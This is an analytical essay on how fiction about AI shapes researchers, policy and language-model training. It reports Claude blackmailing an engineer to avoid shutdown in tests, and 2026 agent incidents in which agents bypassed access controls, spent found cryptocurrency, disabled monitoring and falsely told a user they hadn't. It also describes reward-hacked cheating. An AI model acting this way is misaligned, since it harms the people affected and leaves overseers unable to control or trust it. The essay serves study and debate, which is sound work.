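Engineers rarely build something that a fiction writer invented, and supposed cases often turn out to be wrong, as Dillon (2022) points out in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*. People who talk about fiction's influence on science usually have such cases in mind. One example is the communications satellite, which Arthur C. Clarke proposed in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. Clarke's fiction did lead Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in a failed attempt to design a space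 elevator.

### Six areas of influence

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found less direct forms of influence, which they sorted into six areas:

- Research focus: A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made the team want a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their research ideas. Another researcher, who works on computers and emotion, said that Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour.
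- Career choice: One interviewee named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics.
- Community formation: A major British AI centre named two of its communal areas after Asimov and Banks. One researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them.
- Science communication: Many interviewees had to deal with films such as *The Terminator* and *Star Wars* when they talked to the public. Some used a film as an example, or as a way into explaining why real AI is nothing like it.
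- Ethical thinking: One researcher found Andrei Tarkovsky's films useful for thinking about minds, in addition to what philosophers had written. Another said that Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped to develop an ethical self-awareness.
- Modelling of social and technical futures: Science fiction dominated here, including Kim Stanley Robinson's *Mars* trilogy and Banks's Culture novels. The Bloomsbury group of writers and artists also came up, as a model for life after work.

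Twenty interviews can show that these kinds of influence exist, but not how common each kind is among AI researchers, partly because keen readers may be more willing than others to give an interview about reading. The interviews also can't show what the researchers would have done without the books. A child who already loves machines will probably enjoy Asimov, and may well go into robotics either way. To separate the effect of the stories from the effect of that earlier interest, one would also need to talk to people who loved the same stories and went into unrelated careers.

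Christie and Flaubert didn't write about AI, so their place on the list supports the idea that literature matters to scientists, but not the project's narrower claim that stories about intelligent machines affect research. Even *Neuromancer*, which is about AI, seems to have had more effect on what the team wanted its interface to be like than on what the technology did.

The most worrying finding comes from Dillon, who thinks shared reading helps researchers get along but could also shut out people who don't know the books, especially if most of the authors are white British and American men, as the interviews suggested. Singler went further in an article for the University of Cambridge, claiming that stories written for and by young white men directly influence AI researchers and their research. This influence is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

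### The missing survey and some individual cases

In the Royal Society's 2018 report, the team called for a large survey covering all of these areas except the modelling of futures. The team hoped to use the results to help make the field more diverse. Dillon was still calling for quantitative research in August 2022, and no such survey seems to have appeared since.

Reaching enough researchers is possible. For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Adding a few questions about what they read and watched as teenagers would have produced much of the survey that the Cambridge team wanted.

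The 2018 report also called for detailed studies of individual researchers. Schaffer-Goddard had already written a dissertation on the literary influences on Alan Turing's 1950 paper about machine intelligence. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) examines how literature influenced Herbert Simon, another founder of the field. It draws on Simon's papers at Carnegie Mellon University, which are better evidence than what people remember decades later.

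The evidence for Asimov's influence on Minsky is of the weaker kind. Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) was the first to set out the three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. After it came out, Minsky recalled, "I never stopped thinking about how minds might work." According to *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, the quotation comes from an April 1992 *New York Times* article celebrating Asimov, published half a century after the story and on an occasion when people tend to be generous. AI researchers have also written AI narratives themselves. Minsky co-wrote a thriller, *The Turing Option*, and John McCarthy, who helped to found the field with him, wrote a short story about how hard it is to stop people treating robots as human.

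### Asimov's laws in a report for the US Navy

Dihal cited a 100-page report for the US Navy that refers to Asimov's laws as an example of fiction in official work. She told the University of Cambridge that this was "slightly terrifying", because she regards the laws as a storytelling device.

The report is less alarming than that suggests. The academics who wrote it for the Navy in 2008 were considering how to make military robots behave ethically, and they discussed Asimov's laws as one example of a rule-based morality. Like Dihal, they recognised that the laws don't work even in the stories, where they can lead to deadlock. They rejected the laws for military use because a military robot may have to kill people, which the first law forbids.

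Fiction still affected what they wrote about. They spent several pages on Asimov's laws and on later attempts to repair them, including an extra law from 1974 that requires robots to identify themselves as robots. They also used the film *Stealth* to illustrate a robot that replaces its orders with its own goals. So they took examples and a starting point from fiction, but not their conclusion. Showing that Asimov influenced the Navy would require finding a weapon or a rule that the Navy changed because of him.

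### Stories as training data

Stories can also reach an AI system without first influencing a researcher. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of documents. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its account of model behaviour, the *persona selection model*, that a model has to learn to simulate characters, including science fiction robots, to predict a novel or a film script well. If a user then addresses the model as an AI, it may act like the AIs in the texts it learned from.

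Dillon came close to this idea when the 2018 report was published. She asked in the University of Cambridge article who was "telling AI its narratives", and hoped that more diverse stories would enter the data behind AI systems. But she was worried about machines picking up human prejudices, and the project did not study whether a model might copy the behaviour of fictional machines.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment on this. They trained language models from scratch that differed mainly in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable mentions of characters such as HAL 9000, and replaced the affected documents, about 9% of the total. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents,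 about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Tice and colleagues call the second kind of answer "misaligned", meaning that the AI acts against what its developers intend. They had written the synthetic documents to match about two-thirds of the questions and kept the rest aside, to see whether any effect would carry over. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

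| Text used in training | Questions matched by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is strong, because the model improved just as clearly on questions with no training documents about similar situations as on questions with them. The 9% alone would not be very convincing, since the model was trained on an average of 2,815 such documents for each question, which is close to giving it the answers.

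The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the rate by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. A model guessing between the two answers would score 50%, and the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did no worse than that. Removing discussion of AI helped more, but the filter took out news and technical papers as well as novels, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing fiction alone.

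After pretraining, commercial models are trained further to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the benefit of the good examples lasted. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those examples gave 9% misaligned answers, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model's pretraining included plenty of it. However, when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

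The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and far less capable than the leading ones. Each was expensive to train, so the team could not repeat the experiment to see how much the results varied by chance. The test also only had the models choose between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world.

### Does fiction in particular make a difference?

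The synthetic documents included science fiction passages and plot summaries, as well as research papers, news articles and lectures. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues used only stories. They added 5,219 works of fiction with a likeable AI written in, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol.

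Both sets of stories had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes situations. This may be because most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, or because a small model can't work out from a story about a loyal companion on a raft how it should behave when someone is about to shut it down. The stories did show one encouraging result. When the researchers told the model trained on them to act as the virtuous being they describe, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text.

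Anthropic had more success with stories. It had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, which it had most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

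They therefore generated stories in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them (about ten million words) significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that in experiments with a smaller model, better-behaved versions continued to behave better than the others throughout later training with rewards.

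These stories may have worked better than the *Huckleberry Finn* kind because they showed an AI acting on the principles that the company wanted the model to follow. Claude is also a much more capable model, so it may be better at applying a story to a new situation. But the drop from 65% to 19% doesn't show the effect of fiction alone, because the stories were mixed with other documents. Stories also weren't the most efficient remedy. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the misconduct rate from 22% to around 1% with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma.

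It also doesn't follow that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories might improve a model's behaviour wherever the bad behaviour came from. A direct test, which neither team ran, would remove only the fiction about AI from the training text, leave in the news and research, and compare the resulting model with one trained on everything.

### A different claim from the project's

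The experiments on training data test computer programs, so no result from them would be evidence for the Cambridge team's claim, which was about human readers and viewers.

The two routes also work differently. A film influences the public only if people watch it, and probably more if they find it convincing. Fiction's effect on a language model depends on how much text of a certain kind is in the training data and when the model learns from it. The reviews, plot summaries and forum arguments about *The Terminator* could matter more than the film itself. A story could even affect a model if no human had ever read it, which is presumably true of many of the synthetic stories.

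This makes the problem easier to address, because an AI company can generate millions of words about well-behaved machines and add them to its training data without persuading Hollywood to change its films.

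## Whether exaggerated hopes and fears do harm

The Cambridge team studied stories about AI because it thought distorted ones do harm. In the 2018 report, the Royal Society describes how the stories differ from the technology and what could go wrong if people hope for too much or fear the wrong things.

### The account of harm

On this account, inflated hopes do harm in stages. People expect more than the technology can deliver, and developers encourage them by over-promising. Research money shifts from other fields to the fashionable one. Then the results disappoint, the bubble bursts, and the public loses confidence in the technology and the people who promoted it.

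False fears do harm in other ways. Worrying about humanoid robots could distract people from existing problems that are harder to turn into a good story, such as biased decisions by software, loss of privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure. People might also reject something useful, and *Scary Robots* gives the example of better medical diagnoses. Governments might regulate so heavily that they stifle the industry, or spend years preparing for a problem that never arrives.

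The claim about regulation is hard to test, because almost any outcome would fit it. If false hopes persuaded a government to leave the industry alone, the industry might grow too slowly for lack of support, or too fast and in ways that conflict with society's values. The team gave no example of an AI law that a false fear had made worse, or of a useful AI system that people had rejected because of a story.

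Better evidence for the bubble comes from AI's own past. The team mentioned only briefly that earlier waves of hype and disillusionment had affected AI research. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), Heffernan recounts Minsky's warning in 1984 that the field was about to collapse. *Scary Robots* quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who blamed overenthusiastic predictions by some AI professionals, which excited and sometimes terrified journalists. Such predictions are AI narratives in the team's broad sense, but film-makers had little to do with them.

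### Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change

The team took most of its other evidence from the second workshop, on earlier technologies. The eight speakers all came from universities and included the fusion physicist Steven Cowley, the plant scientist David Baulcombe and the climate scientists Tamsin Edwards and Theodore Shepherd.

Nuclear power inspired both hope and fear. Promises of very cheap electricity made people expect fast progress. The science advanced more slowly than believers expected, which affected public policy and private investment. The mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the thought of invisible radiation made people afraid of the technology, and that fear influenced how governments regulated it.

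Some participants thought the fear had been partly good, because it helped make safety part of the culture among the people who developed nuclear power. The team agreed, and included among its lessons for AI that stories of extreme fear can lead people to consider safety early, in both research and regulation. But the team left this benefit out of the report's summary and its discussion of consequences, so someone who skipped the case study would read only about the harm fear can do.

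This is arguably the most important of the lessons for AI, but the evidence for it is a few people's recollections. Nuclear power also had real disasters, at Windscale in 1957, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and engineers may have become careful because of those. Fear could also have done harm. If it led countries to build fewer reactors and burn more coal, the air pollution may have killed more people than the extra caution saved. People already knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima, so the case shows at most that a well-founded fear can be useful.

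Supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops promised rice enriched with vitamin A for malnourished people, and plants that could survive drought. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would profit. They also worried that genes from crops planted outdoors would spread to other species. The team concluded that a technology can become a "lightning rod" for wider concerns, in this case about globalisation, corporate power and colonialism, and that these concerns can draw debate away from its actual risks and benefits.

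That assumes corporate power isn't one of the actual risks. A farmer who would have to buy seed from the same company every year has a practical reason to object, even if the crop is safe to eat. The team partly accepted this, since its other lesson from GM is that people judge a technology by who benefits and who is at risk. It also compared the role of large companies in GM with their role in AI.

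Climate change is a danger rather than a product. People who see it as a technological problem look for technological answers such as geoengineering, while those who see it as environmental look to politics, economics and human behaviour. The team draws lessons from climate change mostly about communication. Scientists' terms such as "low confidence" and "unlikely" mean different things to different audiences, and a threat that is decades away can leave people feeling powerless or uninterested.

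The team's account of harm covers false hopes and false fears, but it misses the harm of dismissing a true fear because it seems far away. With climate change, for example, the main problem with public opinion for decades was that people worried too little about forecasts that turned out to be broadly right. Someone who complained in 1985 that talk of global warming distracted from smog would have been wrong to dismiss the warming, even though smog mattered.

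All three case studies are about famous controversies. To find out whether exaggerated talk usually harms a technology, the team would also have needed to study technologies that people hyped or feared at first and then adopted without much trouble, such as mobile phones. The case studies also deal mostly with nonfiction, such as officials' promises and arguments over companies, so they provide little evidence about the effects of films.

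### Who decides which fears are false

To call a fear about the future of AI false, someone has to know roughly what AI will be able to do. In 2018 the team was fairly confident that it knew, writing that the stories concentrate on a very small part of AI research or on things that are "decades if not centuries away", and that human-like AI might never be possible. It cited no forecast for either statement.

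Cave, Dihal and Coughlan were more careful in *Scary Robots* a month later. They granted that whether a hope or fear counts as extreme "depends on one's standpoint", because experts disagree widely about AI's potential. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Most of these researchers therefore thought such an outcome unlikely, but 5% is too high to treat the fear as simply false.

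The team also presented a warning as if it were only a hope. As an example of grand hopes for AI, the 2018 report quotes the article in which Hawking, Russell and two other scientists called success in creating AI "the biggest event in human history". The team left out the next sentence, which says it might also be the last, unless people learn to avoid the risks.

### What AI agents did in 2026

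By 2026, companies were giving whole software tasks to AI agents, systems that work through many steps on their own. Some agents did things that nobody had authorised. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had published 19 such cases by mid-October, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In one case from June, a government website blocked a request from an agent doing research. The agent found a way around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both models' written reasoning included the question of whether their actions were ethical, but they went ahead.

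Two OpenAI agents interfered with the company's safeguards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent, working on a repair, had been told not to send messages, and on 3 October it took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another, while migrating a program, removed a connection to the monitoring system and then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Earlier in the year, the company's models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to.

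The cases described here don't look much like *The Terminator*. The agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish a task, and there is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake. A list of 19 cases can't show how often agents misbehave, since that depends on how many tasks they carried out. The list also covers only one company, which finds and publishes its own cases.

But the cases are evidence against the 2018 timetable. The team had contrasted implausible AI with issues that were "already creating challenges today", such as the robustness of digital infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a government website belongs in both categories. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, from AI Futures Project, argues against separating out "speculative risk" and giving it lower priority, and such cases make that separation harder. The team was right that humanoid killer robots are a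 poor picture of the danger, but people have had to deal with machines that disobey sooner than it expected.

### Heffernan's argument: a satire taken literally

Heffernan, a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Canada, thinks the fear of superintelligent machines is unfounded, no matter when they are predicted to arrive, because it comes from fiction, not science. Heffernan was responding to a May 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the signers.

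Heffernan traces the idea to Alan Turing, and thinks he took Samuel Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon* literally. Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel. Its characters fear that machines will evolve and take over, so they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler explained in a later preface that he was making fun of a "specious misuse of analogy".

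Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, speculated in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Good and Minsky then advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the film's computer, HAL, became a goal for AI researchers. Heffernan describes this as a circle in which fiction inspires scientists, who inspire more fiction, without anyone supplying evidence.

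Heffernan also offers a psychological explanation, that people in the AI industry can't face the damage it does to society and the climate, so they unconsciously blame imaginary rogue machines instead. Investors have put billions into AI, while climate scientists with decades of evidence have met denial and delay. Heffernan thinks Kubrick may have lost faith in the scientists' predictions. When he later developed *A.I.*, which Spielberg directed after his death, he insisted on calling it a fairy tale. In the film, a company goes on making robot children while the seas rise. Hermann reads rogue machines in a similar way, treating Skynet as a metaphor for oppressive government in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024).

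Heffernan also objects that Cambridge's Cave and Dihal lost the historical and cultural detail of the 300 works they studied by sorting them into a few categories, and combined fiction with nonfiction without allowing for the differences. Heffernan names Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CFI's intended partner, as one of the institutes that gave academic respectability to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

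*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by two leading safety advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives Heffernan's argument some support. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself a story, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, has an interest in playing down the danger, but any reader can check its description against the book.

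### The safety researchers' reply

An idea that began in a novel can still be true. Turing also gave reasons for his prediction that had nothing to do with *Erewhon*. He said that machines wouldn't die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. These reasons may be weak, but Butler's novel doesn't make them any weaker.

Yudkowsky rejected arguments from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), long before he co-wrote a book full of parables. He complains there that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first respond by comparing it with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Writers invent and select events to make a good story, so their stories aren't a representative sample of what might happen.

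The safety researchers' own argument is about capable systems with the wrong goals, and runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but the score only approximates what they want.
2. The AI may therefore learn to pursue something else, and tests may not reveal it.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system has a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off.
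4. If the system is much more capable than its supervisors, they may not be able to correct it.

This argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious, to hate anyone or to have a body. There is now some evidence for the first two steps. Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who signed the 2023 statement, thinks the Hugging Face hack may have happened because automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training. When a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct.

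Fiction may still have influenced how some models behave, if Anthropic's researchers are right that Claude learned to blackmail people partly from stories about AI. That would be a harm the Cambridge team hadn't considered, and it would make the danger more real.

The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found that its case depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewers thought the book doesn't settle any of these, and perhaps can't. But these are questions about technology and society, and people can work on them without interpreting fiction.

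A 2023 editorial in *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. The philosopher Huw Price, who spoke at the project's third workshop, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. By this principle, the fact that the risk from AI is hypothetical isn't a good enough reason to stop discussing it. But the principle doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is, and taken alone it would justify spending money to prevent any disaster that someone can imagine.

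Heffernan's theory about unconscious motives is hard to test. It may fit some executives, but people can believe something for bad reasons and still be right. Heffernan is more convincing about how the idea spread and how much its supporters still rely on storytelling than about whether the danger is real.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Even a realistic fear could do harm if it drew attention away from other problems. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in all. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

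Participants saw five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, these were all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, all about immediate harms such as bias, or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be. In the third experiment, people rated all three.

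The headlines about existential risk did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings, in points:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
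| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. After the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses, only the 0.18 increase was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in May, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

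This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. The claim in the paper's title that such narratives "do not distract" goes a bit further than the results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She probably wasn't biased in favour of talk about extinction, since she called it "sci-fi doom" in a post announcing the paper, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

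The experiments each took a single session, and the participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who answered straight after reading. Years of headlines could have a different effect. Ratings can also miss distraction, because someone can give every problem a high score. Distraction would be easier to detect if people had to choose, for example by dividing a fixed sum of money between research on bias and research on loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks in earlier experiments, but their main test of distraction uses the ratings.

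These studies also didn't test the exact claim in the 2018 report. The Cambridge team was concerned about humanoid robots and implausible AI, while the participants read sober news about existential risk. A picture of the Terminator might be more distracting, or people might take it less seriously.

### Distraction in governments and research funding

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, distinguishes individuals, who can worry about two things at once, from institutions such as parliaments and research funders, which have limited time and money. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make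 documented harms less visible.

The argument about institutions depends on several claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses one by one. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't mean people paid less attention to present harms. In another version, the talk makes technology executives more prominent, and they use their position to resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. The paper accepts that this could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made the executives prominent.

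A scholar whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed suggested how distraction might happen without anyone planning it. The scholar said that books about advanced AI by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories", which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Officials and funders are presumably drawn to good stories too. Researchers could test whether this affects policy and funding by comparing how much money and parliamentary time went to bias or privacy before and after 2023, in countries where human extinction became a major topic and in countries where it didn't.

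## What policymakers took from the research

The Cambridge team expected stories to reach governments through voters, or through films that politicians had seen. Its research on those stories could also reach governments directly. A citation is the easiest evidence of this to find, but it shows only that somebody had the document. A record of a researcher advising a committee is better evidence, because it shows that politicians heard the argument. A later change to an official text in the direction the researcher wanted is stronger still. Even that proves little if the politicians would have written the same thing anyway, so it matters who else was recommending it.

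### A committee visits Cambridge

In June 2017, the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, appointed a committee of 13 members to consider the implications of AI. In *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, the committee concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It had discussed a world without work and machines far cleverer than people, but it believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Cambridge team cited the committee in its own report eight months later, so the documented influence runs from the Lords to the researchers.

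The committee had nonetheless largely anticipated one of the Cambridge team's main complaints, which was about portraying AI with a human body. It wrote that AI in popular culture is "light-years away" from the reality, and that people who relied on films and the media could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions".

CFI had plenty of opportunity to suggest this. It made five written submissions to the committee, two of them jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On 16 November 2017, six committee members visited Cambridge. They went to Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups, then to CFI, where Dillon, Dihal and Singler gave a presentation on AI narratives. By then the team had held three of its four workshops.

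According to the committee's note of the visit, Dillon spoke about the importance of fiction to policymaking and called science fiction a "repository of thought experiments". She told the peers that the real issue was AI systems that were incompetent, or whose values were not sufficiently aligned with society's, rather than malevolent machines. Singler described three short films about AI, which her team had released with surveys to find out what the public thought.

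According to the note, Dihal told the peers that the picture of humans and machines in Asimov's laws of robotics formed the basis of regulations used by the US Navy. This seems to refer to the 2008 report for the Navy, and if so it is wrong, because that report was not a regulation and it rejected the laws. Dihal may have put it more carefully than the note-taker did. Either way, an exaggerated claim about AI got into a parliamentary document. It probably did no harm, because the committee's recommendations on autonomous weapons concern only how the British government defines them.

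### Whether the committee used what it heard

The House of Lords committee did not cite CFI among the many sources for its discussion of "public narratives". It cited four witnesses, including the computer scientist Toby Walsh and the online grocer Ocado, who had complained that Hollywood and sensational reporting gave people an unduly negative view of AI. Walsh and another professor, John Naughton, had also said that talk of superintelligence distracts people from immediate problems. The committee cited three witnesses, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, for a warning that AI could meet the same public hostility as GM crops, which the Cambridge team had discussed at its second workshop. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the committee that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks.

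The peers therefore heard most of the project's argument from people outside CFI. On their other visits, the director of Microsoft's laboratory also told them AI was overhyped, and Healx, a start-up looking for treatments for rare diseases, said the hype led people to think AI worked like magic. So many witnesses said similar things that the committee would probably have called the hopes and fears unrealistic even if it had never met Dillon.

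The visit could still have affected the wording. The Royal Society was also making the argument in public by then. In its *The stories we all tell about technology*, published in December 2017, Odell contrasted the usual stories about human-like AI with systems that help doctors detect breast cancer or help emergency services respond to floods. The best evidence would be a draft of the committee's report from before 16 November. If the humanoid robot was already in that draft, the committee didn't get it from the visit.

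The committee clearly drew on the Royal Society's earlier machine learning project, which was separate from the research on stories. It quoted the Society's evidence on public attitudes and gave several figures from the Ipsos MORI survey, including the finding that only 3% of people claimed to know at least a fair amount about machine learning.

The committee and the Cambridge team also agreed that governments shouldn't try to control how AI is discussed. The committee wrote that it was not for the government to intervene directly in how the media reported on AI, or to promote an "entirely positive view" of it. In its own report, the Royal Society called attempts to control public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable". The dates suggest that any borrowing was from the Lords, though most British public bodies would say the same about press freedom. The committee's practical proposal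 in this chapter, which had little to do with stories, was that companies should tell people when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them.

### Cave's advice on national risks

Cave gave evidence to a different Lords committee on 13 January 2021. The transcript, the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), begins with the risks of depending on technology. A peer then asked which technological risks were missing from the government's national risk assessment.

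Cave replied that the assessment was wrongly organised. It listed cyberattacks and disinformation as separate risks, alongside others such as flooding, when AI was a general technology that could affect almost everything on the list. He asked the peers to imagine a similar committee considering the steam engine 200 years earlier. Its members might have made rules to stop engines exploding but missed the industrialisation of warfare, the growth of cities and the rise of communism and fascism. He suggested starting from a few bad outcomes, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI could make each more likely.

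Lord O'Shaughnessy, who had asked the question, said he loved Cave's analogy of an imaginary committee two centuries ago. The analogy was a very short story, and it got a politician's attention immediately. But Cave was advising on how to plan for risks, not presenting the project's findings about narratives. Another witness, John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, wondered whether science fiction writers might be better guides than policy analysts to how risks combine.

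CFI clearly had access to legislators, and that counts as advising them. This access is harder to credit to the research on stories, which was one of CFI's ten sub-projects when the first committee visited.

### What the university claimed

Cambridge presented AI Narratives as an example of successful research in REF 2021, the national research assessment. According to the university's summary, the project "alerted policymakers and industrial partners" to the influence of narratives and their importance for policy and regulation. The university also mentions collaboration with Boeing and UNESCO.

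"Alerted" is a modest claim, since the team could alert six peers in one short meeting. The summary doesn't name a policymaker, a law or a guideline, or explain what Boeing and UNESCO did differently as a result. It also gives no corroboration, although the official form has a section for it. Universities often fill this section with letters from the organisations they worked with. A grateful letter shows that someone valued the research, but stronger evidence for UNESCO would be a passage in its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI that the drafters had changed after talking to the team.

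Universities have an incentive to make these cases sound impressive. Impact counted for a quarter of the marks in the 2021 assessment, and the results affect how much public money a university gets. Each university also chooses which cases to enter, so it can leave out research that ministers ignored. A case study is therefore useful for finding where research may have had influence, but not for judging how much it had. Some of the industrial partners may not have needed alerting, since the REF 2021 table of grants lists DeepMind and PwC, which were already funding the work.

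The connection with Boeing may be more specific than the summary suggests. *Professor Sarah Dillon*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), mentions that Dillon used collaborative storytelling games to examine people's assumptions about autonomous flight. The profile doesn't name Boeing, but an aircraft maker would have an obvious use for this research. Engineers making up a story about a pilotless flight may discover, for example, that they had all assumed passengers would be happy to board.

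### *Storylistening*

Dillon later wrote the most developed proposal for using stories in government, *Storylistening* (2021), with Craig. Craig had worked on the 2018 report and was a former director of the Government Office for Science, which brings scientific advice to ministers. Dillon and Craig argue that recent political events have exposed the limits of "technocratic evidence", and that people who make public decisions should also learn from stories. Their proposal differs from the more common advice that officials should tell better stories.

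CSaP lists four functions that stories can have in public decisions, and the book applies them to climate change, the economy, nuclear power and AI. Suppose, for example, that officials deciding whether to let an AI system assign patients to hospital beds first read Forster's *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a vast Machine until it breaks down.

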